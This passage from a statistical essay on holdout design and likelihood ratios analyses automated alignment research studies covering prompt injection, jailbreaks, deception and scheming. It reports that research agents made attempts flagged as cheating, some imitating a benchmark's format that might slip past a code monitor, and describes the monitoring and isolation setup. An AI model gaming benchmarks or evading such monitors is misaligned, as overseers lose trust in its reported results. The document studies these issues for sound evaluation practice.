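The estimated error depends heavily on what each fold leaves out. Suppose the team with the invented data leaves out one model at a time and predicts its effect from the other members of its family. The typical error is 2.1 points for the 11 models that have a relative in the data, compared with 9.8 points when the team left out whole families. Both figures are correct, but the first applies to a new model from a known family and the second to a model from a new family.

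Families are often nested, with fine-tunes inside base models and base models inside developers, so a team has several levels to choose from. The following steps lead to a defensible choice:

1. Decide what will be new when people use the method. If it has to work on new base models, each fold must leave out a base model together with all its descendants.
2. List what each holdout might share with the others, such as a base model, a developer's recipe, a teacher model or training data. For tasks and attacks, list the template, the original question and the author.
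3. Join any groups that have a link which the claim says will be absent. For a claim about new base models, a merge of models from families A and B either puts both families in one group or has to be dropped.
4. Where the lineage is unknown, compare the models' weights or outputs, and join groups that appear related.
5. Rebuild everything that used the omitted group, including thresholds, reference scores and the choice of test items. Gröger and colleagues recalculated parts of COMPASS in this way although it has no fitted parameters.
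6. Count the test items that share anything on the list with the development set. If the split is sound, the count is zero for every kind of link that the claim rules out.

The team should settle the grouping before it sees any results, because otherwise it can choose the level at which the method does best. If a model's origin is unclear, the team can run the analysis twice, once with the model in the suspected family and once with it on its own, and report the less favourable result.

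Testing on coarser groups is more relevant to new families, but leaves fewer groups. Joining families B and C, as in the previous section, would widen the jackknife interval from [2.3, 30.2] to [−2.1, 34.6]. The next coarser level can still be worth running as a check. A large drop in performance at that level, like the drop from 0.81 to −0.54 for merges, is a warning even if five paradigms are too few to estimate the size of the drop.

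If the known links join all the holdouts into one group, as a shared teacher model would, the team can't split them and has to test a model from outside the group.

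## How much each further success should raise confidence

The effective number of holdouts describes how precisely a study estimates an average effect. A reader deciding whether to trust a method may instead want to know how much a run of successes should raise their confidence that the method works in general. That depends on what else could have produced the successes, so the calculation needs at least one rival explanation.

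### Twelve successes in four families

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by the probability that each gives to the observed results:

P(results, if the first hypothesis is true) / P(results, if the second is true)

The first hypothesis's new odds are its prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If these are the only two hypotheses, a ratio of 16 raises its probability from 50% to 94%, or from 10% to 64%.

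In the invented data set, attack success fell on all 12 held-out models. The general hypothesis is that this happened because the defence works on every model. The trait hypothesis is that the defence works only in families with some favourable trait, such as a style of refusal that the defence strengthens. Assume that each family has the trait with probability one half, independently of the others, and that all its models inherit it.

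The general hypothesis then predicts 12 successes with certainty. The trait hypothesis predicts them only if all four families have the trait, which has a probability of 1/2⁴. The results therefore favour the general hypothesis by a factor of 16. An analyst who treated the models as 12 separate coin tosses would calculate 2¹² = 4,096 and raise a probability of 10% to 99.8%. The difference comes from the eight models tested after the first one in their family. Once the first model has succeeded, both hypotheses predict that the others in its family will too, so those eight successes don't favour either hypothesis.

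Full inheritance is a strong assumption because fine-tuning can remove a trait. If each relative of a successful model succeeds with probability 0.9 under the trait hypothesis, all eight succeed with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and the ratio rises from 16 to 16/0.43, or about 37. A success on a relative then multiplies the ratio by only 1.11, while a success in a new family doubles it, so one success in a new family raises the ratio about as much as six or seven successes on relatives.

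A constant probability of 0.9 is reasonable for small families but too low for large ones, because after 50 successes in a family the next is surely more likely than 90%. With a constant 0.9, a hundred further relatives in one family would multiply the ratio by almost 38,000, more than 15 new families would. The beta-binomial model used earlier for attack templates lets the probability rise with each success. If the second model in a family succeeds with probability 0.9 after one success, the third succeeds with probability 0.94 after two and the sixth with probability 0.98 after five. The eight relatives then multiply 16 by only 1.7, and a hundred further relatives in one family less than double the ratio.

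### How the answer depends on the premises

| Premises | Likelihood ratio for the 12 successes |
|---|---|
| Every model is a separate coin toss | 4,096 |
| Relatives succeed with probability 0.7 | 278 |
| Relatives succeed with probability 0.9 | 37 |
| Relatives' chances rise with each success (beta-binomial) | 27 |
| Full inheritance | 16 |
| Full inheritance, and the general hypothesis predicts success on 95% of models | 8.6 |
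| Full inheritance, with a 10% chance that a common cause gave every family the trait | 6.4 |
| Full inheritance, with the trait's frequency unknown | 5 |
| Full inheritance, with the trait in 80% of families | 2.4 |

The ratio also depends on how common the trait is. If 80% of families have the trait, four successful families are unsurprising. If its frequency is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the chance that four families all have it is 1/5. Each success is then evidence that the trait is common, which makes the next success less surprising, so even 12 successful families would give a ratio of only 13. However, if nearly every family has the trait, the trait hypothesis is almost the same as the general one in practice.

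A common cause, such as a shared teacher model, limits the ratio no matter how many families the researchers test. If there is a 10% chance that the common cause gave every family the trait, the ratio cannot exceed 10.

The table also assumes that the researchers reported every family they tested. If they tested eight and reported only four of those where the defence worked, the trait hypothesis gives a 64% chance that it would work in at least four, and the ratio falls to 1.6.

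Estimating the values 0.5 and 0.9 requires data that include failures, so the twelve successes aren't enough. The values have to come from tests of earlier methods on several members of several families, or from judgment. A paper that relies on judgment should give the ratio for a range of values.

### Successes and failures on close relatives

A failure on a relative can tell us much more than a success. Suppose the general hypothesis allows for failures on 1% of models, and the trait hypothesis is the version that gives relatives a 0.9 probability of success. The table shows how the next result would change the ratio.

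| Next holdout | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relative of a successful model | multiply by 1.1 | divide by 10 |
| First model from a new family | multiply by 1.98 | divide by 50 |

One failure on a relative cancels about 24 successes on relatives. A success is likely under both hypotheses, so it hardly distinguishes them, but a failure is ten times as likely under the trait hypothesis. A failure in a new family is even stronger evidence against the general hypothesis, though it cancels only about six successes in new families.

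If relatives always inherit the trait, the trait hypothesis rules out a failure on a relative, so a failure would count against both hypotheses. It would suggest a third, for example that some fine-tuning removes whatever the defence depends on. A failure on a relative is easier to investigate than a failure in a new family, because close relatives have few differences that could explain why the defence worked on one and not the other.

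The asymmetry holds only if the general hypothesis is ambitious. A weaker hypothesis might be that the defence works on 80% of models regardless of family. A failure on a relative has a probability of 0.2 under this hypothesis and 0.1 under the trait hypothesis, so it doubles the odds of the weaker hypothesis relative to the trait hypothesis. A success slightly lowers those odds. Researchers should therefore decide what "works generally" means before they see the results.

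### What else related holdouts can show

Testing several models from a family makes the result for that family more certain. Suppose one in five models from families without the trait succeeds by luck. One success from each of the four families then gives a ratio of 7.7, because any of the four might have been luck. The 12 successes in the invented data, from families of 6, 3, 2 and 1, give 12.7 if inheritance is otherwise full. Extra models from the same families bring the ratio closer to 16 but can't raise it above that.

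Related models are also useful for studying model size. Developers often release several sizes of a model trained in much the same way, so comparing them shows whether a defence weakens as models get larger. Comparing a small model from one developer with a large one from another mixes the effect of size with the effects of every other difference between them.

A single model related to those already tested can even be the most informative holdout available. Say a reader initially gives 40% to the general hypothesis, 40% to the trait hypothesis with full inheritance, and 20% to the hypothesis that the defence works only on small models. If all 12 tested models are small, their successes raise the general hypothesis to 64% and the small-model hypothesis to 32%. A success in a fifth family of small models would then raise the general hypothesis only to 65%, while a success on a large member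 of family A would raise it to 94%, because the small-model hypothesis predicts a failure there.

### The debate over varied evidence

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. It seemed almost self-evident until *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) described cases in which it fails.

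In their model, an instrument reports whether some consequence of a hypothesis holds. The instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a whatever the truth. Two positive reports about the same consequence support the hypothesis more if they come from two independent instruments than from one, but only if

2(1 − a)(1 − r) < 1

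In one example, a and r are both 0.2, the hypothesis starts at 0.5, and the consequence holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive reports raise the hypothesis to 0.80 if they come from one instrument and to 0.77 if they come from two. An unreliable instrument that gives positive reports at random only a fifth of the time is unlikely to give two in a row, so a second positive report from the same instrument is evidence that it is reliable, and here that evidence outweighs the benefit of independence.

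Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as randomisers, because many have a systematic bias and will give the same report every time. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, because the source would repeat itself whether it was biased or reliable. With the numbers from the example, one instrument now raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.65 however many reports it gives, while two independent instruments still raise it to 0.77. The variety-of-evidence thesis therefore holds when sources are either fully shared or fully independent. But Claveau found that when sources are partially independent, a little more independence could reduce support for the hypothesis if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

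In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found more exceptions by letting the two reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. Fully independent sources still always gave more support than a single source. But testing two consequences instead of one sometimes gave less support, even when the sources were probably reliable. When they allowed partial independence, slightly increasing the variety of consequences failed to increase support in about 28% of the combinations of values they examined. They stress that this share is not a probability, because some combinations are more realistic than others. They keep the thesis as a rule of thumb.

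Some of these exceptions may come from the way Claveau measured partial independence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that the measure is inconsistent and proposes a simpler, linear one. Under the linear measure, the exceptions Claveau found between full dependence and full independence disappear. Landes considers only two pieces of evidence at a time and doesn't address the exceptions that come from testing different consequences.

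In another model, reliable sources can make mistakes and biased sources respond partly to the truth. Osimani and Landes report in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* that the variety of evidence thesis fails in this model too, but over a considerably smaller range of cases. It fails when the biased source has a higher ratio of true to false positives than the reliable one. For example, if a reliable test detects 80% of real effects and gives false positives 5% of the time, a biased test that detects every real effect would meet this condition if its false-positive rate were below 6.25%. In a summary of their work, *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, they conclude that the value of evidence depends on assumptions about how it arose.

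The philosopher Paul Horwich instead counts evidence as varied if it rules out many competing hypotheses. Bovens and Hartmann object that this stretches the ordinary meaning of variety, since a single observation could then count as more varied than another. *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses* finds that Horwich's approach supports the thesis, though only within a relatively narrow domain. The approach is useful for choosing holdouts even if "variety" is the wrong word for it. In the earlier example, the large member of family A was the best next test because it could rule out the small-model hypothesis.

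### Which conditions carry over to holdouts

The comparison between the general and trait hypotheses is a special case of Claveau's model. A family with the trait is like a positively biased source, because the defence succeeds there whether or not it works in general, while a family without the trait is like a reliable source. If half the families have the trait, the model's formulas give a ratio of 2 for two successes in one family and 4 for two successes in different families, as in the calculation above.

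Bovens and Hartmann's exception is less likely to apply to families. It requires a and r both to be below one half, which means that the source is probably unreliable and would give positive results by chance less than half the time. If a worthless defence appears to work on half of all models, a is 0.5 and independent sources always do better. Family members also tend to respond alike, which fits a systematic bias better than a randomiser. But the exception could apply to an untested experimental set-up that has just produced a surprising success. If a faulty set-up would rarely show a success, repeating the experiment may be more informative than moving to another equally doubtful set-up.

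The exceptions that Claveau and Grenier found are more relevant when several tests share a grader, such as a language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Their main example can be read as such a case. The grader has a 75% chance of being accurate and about an 8% chance of always reporting that the defence worked; otherwise it always reports that the defence failed. A good defence stops any given type of attack a third of the time, and a bad one 1% of the time. The first reported success raises the probability that the defence is good from 50% to 79%. A second, on a different type of attack, lowers it to 67%, because even a good defence usually fails, so two reported successes suggest that the grader always reports success. If an independent grader had judged the second test, the probability would have risen to 93%.

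When consequences are fully shared or fully independent, this reversal can't happen if a good defence is at least as likely to succeed on each test as a bad one is to fail. A defence that supposedly works almost everywhere meets this condition, but one expected to stop only a minority of attacks may not. Claveau and Grenier's numerical results indicate that the condition no longer rules out the reversal when consequences are partially independent.

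All these comparisons also assume that each holdout provides equally strong evidence on its own, which is often untrue. If luck would produce an apparent success on 90% of models in families without the trait, a success on one model from a new family multiplies the ratio by only 1.05. That is less than the 1.11 from a carefully tested relative, so a team does better to test a relative carefully than to add a new family it can only test badly.

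### Why one study has several effective numbers

The effective number of holdouts depends on the question and the outcome, so a study cannot report one number for every purpose. In the invented data, the variance-based number for an average effect on unseen families is about 3.0, but the same 12 models can have very different effective numbers for other questions or outcomes.

How much each result counts depends on the claim and the outcome measured. For a claim about the 12 tested models, all 12 results count in full. ρ can also differ between outcomes, even when the models are the same. Suppose the researchers also measured how often the defence makes models refuse harmless requests, and found that these effects had a ρ of 0.1 instead of 0.94. The effective number for the average increase in such refusals would be 9.1.

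The rival explanation can change the number even more. Counting the doublings in a likelihood ratio gives the equivalent number of independent successes, if each success has a probability of one half under the rival. If the rival is that each success was separate luck, the ratio is 4,096, or 12 doublings, so the 12 successes count as 12. They count as four against the trait hypothesis with full inheritance, and as zero against the hypothesis that the defence works only on small models, if all 12 models are small.

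If every possible rival is counted, the smallest of these numbers is nearly always zero, because some rival will predict the same results on every tested model. A cautious reader therefore can't just use the smallest number, so researchers have to name the rivals they consider plausible and say how strongly their holdouts count against each one.

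## A worked reading of two automated alignment research studies

In 2026, researchers working at or with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents proposed training methods, ran the experiments and built on one another's results. Agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days, so the case for the winning methods depends heavily on holdouts.

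### Ten failures and ten hidden benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had agents work on ten alignment failures, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). For each failure, they chose a small open model that still had it as the target. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results on a leaderboard. Each attempt was a program that trained the target for about 30 minutes. The agents made between 151 and 221 attempts per failure, except for reward hacking, where they made 44.

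The agents tried to improve the target on three to five development benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained target's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues then tested the leading method on a held-out benchmark, which measured the same failure with different material. The method beat the untrained target in all ten cases.

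The table combines several of the study's tables and figures. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark made from text-adventure games.

| Target model | Failure | Gap closed in development | Held-out benchmark | Larger model (size ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Sycophancy | 26% | SYCON-Bench | Qwen3.5-4B (2.0) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Prompt injection | 79% | InjecAgent | Qwen3.5-4B (2.0) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Reward hacking | 96% | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | Qwen3.5-4B (2.0) |
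| Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks | 67% | StrongREJECT | Olmo-3-7B (1.8) |
| Phi-4-mini | Privacy violation | 57% | PrivaCI-Bench, one part | Phi-4 14B (3.7) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Power seeking | 41% | MACHIAVELLI, unseen games | Phi-4 14B (4.7) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Hallucination | 40% | SummEdits | Llama-3.1-8B (2.7) |
| Olmo-3-7B | Social bias | 60% | Scenes with WinoBias occupations | Phi-4 14B (2.0) |
| Olmo-3-7B | Concealing uncertainty | 39% | SciQ | Phi-4 14B (2.0) |
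| Gemma-2-2B | Deception | 82% | DeceptionBench | Gemma-2-9B (4.5) |

In the invented data set, one defence was tested on 12 holdouts. Here each failure has its own method, and each method was tested on one held-out benchmark. The ten successes are therefore evidence that the research procedure tends to produce fixes that work beyond the benchmarks used to find them. There is much less evidence that any particular fix is general.

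### Isolation and selection

Chen and colleagues took strong precautions against leakage. They stored the held-out questions under a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading them. An agent could only submit a trained model and receive summary scores. The researchers concealed the hidden benchmark's identity from the agents, but not its existence. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read each program before it ran and rejected any that used benchmark data. A later check of all 1,601 attempts flagged 39 as cheating, and none of those was a method the study reports.

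These precautions kept the agents from seeing the test questions, but the held-out sets were still related to the development sets. For power seeking, the agents developed methods on some MACHIAVELLI games, and Chen and colleagues tested those methods on others. For privacy, the held-out set was the part of PrivaCI-Bench that covers the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the agents could use the rest of the benchmark for development. In ten of the flagged attempts, the agents had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. If a similar attempt had escaped the monitor, it might also have scored well on a held-out set in the same format. Chen and colleagues describe these two holdouts as tests of new scenarios, not of new data sets.

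The ten-out-of-ten result uses the method with the best development score for each failure, so the held-out scores did not affect which method was tested. For the larger models and a set of simulated conversations, Chen and colleagues instead chose, from the leading methods (the top three, according to an appendix), the one with the best held-out score. As they point out, this turns the held-out benchmark into a validation set. The larger-model tests reused that benchmark, so they are not entirely independent of the selection.

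The resulting bias is probably small. With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points. If the three methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best of them would appear about 3 points better than it is. Some of that overestimate could carry over to the larger model's score, because the questions are the same.

### Counting the ten successes

The ten failures involve five target models, in groups of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. If results on the same target were perfectly correlated, the unequal-size formula would give an effective number of 100/22, or 4.5. Grouping by held-out source instead gives 8.3, because only MACHIAVELLI appears twice. MACHIAVELLI also links the Qwen and Llama targets, and merging those two groups leaves groups of 5, 2, 2 and 1, with an effective number of 2.9.

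Perfect correlation within a target is an extreme assumption, and the development scores show no sign of it. The methods for Qwen3.5-2B closed 26%, 79% and 96% of the gap, a wider range than that of the five targets' averages. Applying the earlier variance decomposition to the table's third column gives a negative estimate of ρ. But with only ten results in five groups, the approximate 95% interval for ρ extends up to about 0.7. Held-out results might also be correlated differently from these development scores.

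The table gives the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure in a new case, where failure means the leading method doesn't beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. This bound is valid if the ten cases are a fair sample of the cases a reader cares about.

| Assumption | Independent successes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results are independent | 10 | 26% |
| ρ = 0.5 within each target (beta-binomial model) | | 35% |
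| Results on one target always agree | 5 | 45% |
| The two MACHIAVELLI results also always agree | 4 | 53% |
| The outcome depends only on the type of training | 3 | 63% |

The third row uses 5 instead of 4.5 because, when each group succeeds or fails as a whole, the chance of seeing no failures depends on the number of groups, not their sizes. The last row is a rough guess based on the agents' proposals. About 98% of the 1,601 attempts used one of three types of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. If each type works on every failure or on none, there may be only three independent outcomes.

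Even the 26% upper bound in the first row may be higher than readers expect after ten successes out of ten, though the true failure rate could still be close to zero. The bounds apply only to new cases that resemble the old ones. Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures with public benchmarks, and for each one they chose the usable model with the most room to improve. The bounds therefore don't cover a rare failure with no benchmark.

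### How easily a narrow fix passes one benchmark

In one experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it widened the gap by 12% on one held-out benchmark and closed 2% of it on another. According to a figure in the paper's first version, the method also closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so this narrow fix would have passed the main study's hidden test.

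Three more teams each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark. In every case, the winning method improved one of three unseen benchmarks and made the other two worse. Across the four experiments, a narrow fix clearly improved about a third of the unseen benchmarks.

If a narrow fix passes a hidden benchmark a third of the time and a general fix always passes, one success multiplies the odds that a fix is general by about three. That is modest evidence for any one of the ten methods, but the ten successes together are strong evidence that the fixes are not all narrow. If they were all narrow, the chance of ten successes would be 1 in 59,049 if the results are independent, and still only 1 in 243 if the five targets each count once. The one-third figure is rough because it comes from four methods and two kinds of failure. The main study's methods also had to improve several benchmarks at once,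 which should make narrow fixes less common.

The same reasoning applies to side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it significantly lowered the target's score on any of three tests of general ability. Scores on one of these, IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was within its margin of error, so every method passed. But if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of ten falls out of ten would be 1 in 1,024, or 1 in 32 if the five targets each count once. Together, the results therefore suggest that the methods do make models worse at following instructions, though no single result could establish this. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

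### Which larger models, and whose relatives

Chen and colleagues reran each selected training program on a bigger model to test whether the methods work at a larger scale. The gain persisted in all ten cases. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the methods as effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is the highest of the ten size ratios, and in six of the tests the larger model was about twice the target's size or less.

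Six of the ten larger models belong to the same series as their target. Three of these are Qwen3.5-4B, and the others are Gemma-2-9B, Phi-4 14B (for privacy) and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B is an especially close relative of its target, since Zhu and colleagues traced layers of Llama 3.2 3B back to it. These six tests mainly support the claim that a method still works on a larger model from the same family.

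The other four tests changed the family as well. Two methods developed on Olmo-3-7B and one developed on Llama-3.2-3B worked on Phi-4 14B, and the jailbreak method developed on Phi-4-mini worked on Olmo-3-7B. Of the ten tests, these four are the most informative about unseen families, because no relative of the larger model was used to develop the method. But they involve only two larger models. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a method fails to transfer to another family is 53% if the four results are independent, and 78% if results on the same larger model always agree.

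The larger-model tests added no new families to the study. Phi-4 14B was a new model, but Phi-4-mini was already a target, and Olmo-3-7B was the target for two other failures. The targets and larger models in the main experiments come from five families. For a claim about families in general, the ten tests at two sizes therefore provide at most five independent groups, not 20 independent holdouts.

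### One auditor and one judge

Chen and colleagues also tested the selected methods with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and a judge scores the result. They ran conversations of one, three and five turns for each failure. The trained model was safer than the untrained one in almost every comparison, at both sizes. The 30 comparisons at each size come from testing the same ten methods at three conversation lengths, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent comparisons would.

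Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in all of these audits. Because it scored both the trained and untrained models, any general leniency or strictness largely cancels out, but a bias towards something the training introduced, such as firm, short refusals, would not. Comparing the ten results wouldn't reveal this bias, because all the holdouts would share it. Sonnet's habits as an auditor also limit which scenarios it invents.

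The held-out benchmarks reduce this concern because they don't all depend on one judge. Some grade answers with fixed rules and others with a language model. Rescoring the saved conversations with a judge from another developer would be a further check and would require no new training. Adding a second auditor would take more compute because it would mean rerunning the conversations.

### What the count leaves untouched

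These counts don't weaken the individual results. The deception method made Gemma-2-2B less deceptive on DeceptionBench, and Qwen3.5-2B appearing three times elsewhere in the table doesn't change that. Someone who wants to fix one of the ten failures in one of the tested models can use the corresponding result directly.

Chen and colleagues also don't claim a failure rate for new cases. They limit their conclusions to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they call those measures proxies. They also note that they didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training. They dropped the word "Reliably" from the title when they revised the paper. The small number of independent groups matters most when judging how reliably the procedure would work on new failures and new models.

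### A more distant test

The earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), included a test much further from the development set. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model helps train a stronger one. This is meant to resemble humans supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base.

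The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the student does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by refining four earlier methods. After five more days and 800 hours of combined agent time, the agents reached 0.97 on chat tasks.

Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on kinds of task they had not seen during development.

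| Test | Best method | Second-best method |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Held-out coding | 0.47 | made results worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4, production training | no statistically significant gain | not tested |

The mathematics and coding tests changed the task but apparently kept the same two Qwen models. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but the test on Claude Sonnet 4 gave no evidence of the smaller but useful gain that those scores might have suggested for other models. Anthropic concludes that agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given, so their methods may not work elsewhere.

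Under the likelihood-ratio model, a failure in a new family can outweigh several successes on close relatives. But the absence of a significant gain is weaker evidence than a demonstrated failure. Anthropic's summary gives no confidence interval, so the true gain could be zero or too small for the test to detect. Several things also changed at once, including the model family, scale and training system. Anthropic says it used a quite simple scoring method and tried only one idea, and it suspects the result reflects these limits of an early trial rather than a more fundamental problem.

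The distant test therefore gives a reason to doubt that the method works everywhere, but doesn't explain why it failed there. Anthropic could have narrowed down the cause by trying the method first on a larger Qwen model, then on a model of similar size from another developer, and only then on Claude. If the method had failed on the other developer's model, the change of model family would be a more likely cause than the production system.

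The August study has no equivalent of the Sonnet 4 test, because none of its methods went from a small open model to a production model. Chen and colleagues had agents work on GLM-4-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On the early Opus model, agents powered by Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. In all three cases, the agents optimised the audit score on the same model whose result was reported, so these are development scores. They suggest that the search can work on large models, but they don't show whether a method found on a small model also works on a large one.

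After the April study, Anthropic advised letting agents test their ideas on several domains and data sets during development. Chen and colleagues let agents test on several benchmarks, and their single-benchmark experiments suggest that this matters. But each team in the main experiments worked on one target model, so its method could exploit that model's peculiarities.

### Whether automated results share errors

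*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the counting problem for automated research as a whole. It was published in May 2026, between the two studies. In its hypothetical example, AI agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Ten independent papers would make scheming look very unlikely, but if they all rest on the same false assumption, all ten could be wrong.

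Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming. Each paper would wrongly clear a scheming system 20% of the time and would always clear a safe one. If ten independent papers all clear the system, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 40 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the papers' shared assumption is false, in which case all ten would clear the system whether or not it is scheming. The probability then falls only to about 1 in 80, and further papers with the same assumption hardly lower it.

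Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. Agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers may have the same biases, and projects may use the same methods and concepts. They argue that these correlations will be stronger in automated research than in human research, and harder to detect because agents produce so much research. They also warn that groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two papers are correlated.

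Chen and colleagues answer that fixing known failures is comparatively safe to automate. In the first version of their paper, they said this was because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version more cautiously contrasts pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations with open-ended human judgment. They also acknowledge, citing Bowkis and colleagues, that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

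This answers one part of the argument well. A persuasive description can't get a useless method through a hidden benchmark, so the benchmark catches some errors that a human reviewer might miss. But this doesn't address how to combine the ten results. Claude Opus 4.8 devised all ten methods, Claude models wrote the literature reviews and monitored the code, and the same researchers chose the benchmarks. Agents working on the same problem also tended to choose the same approach, with 98% of the sycophancy attempts using self-distillation and 95% of the power-seeking attempts using preference optimisation. If the benchmarks miss some form of bad behaviour, several fixes could leave it in place while their scores improve.

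### What such reports should state

Chen and colleagues already publish most of the information needed for these counts, although readers have to gather the names of the larger models from figure labels. A report on automated alignment research should state:

- which claim the holdouts support: that one method works widely, or that the research procedure tends to find methods that work;
- the name and base model of every model used in development and testing, with a note of which are relatives;
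- the source of each held-out set, and whether any other part of that source was used in development;
- how many methods competed, how the researchers chose the winner, and which held-out scores influenced the choice;
- the effect on each holdout with its confidence interval, including any failures and side effects;
- which models served as researcher, monitor, auditor and judge;
- what changed between development and each transfer test, so that readers can tell a change of size from a change of family.
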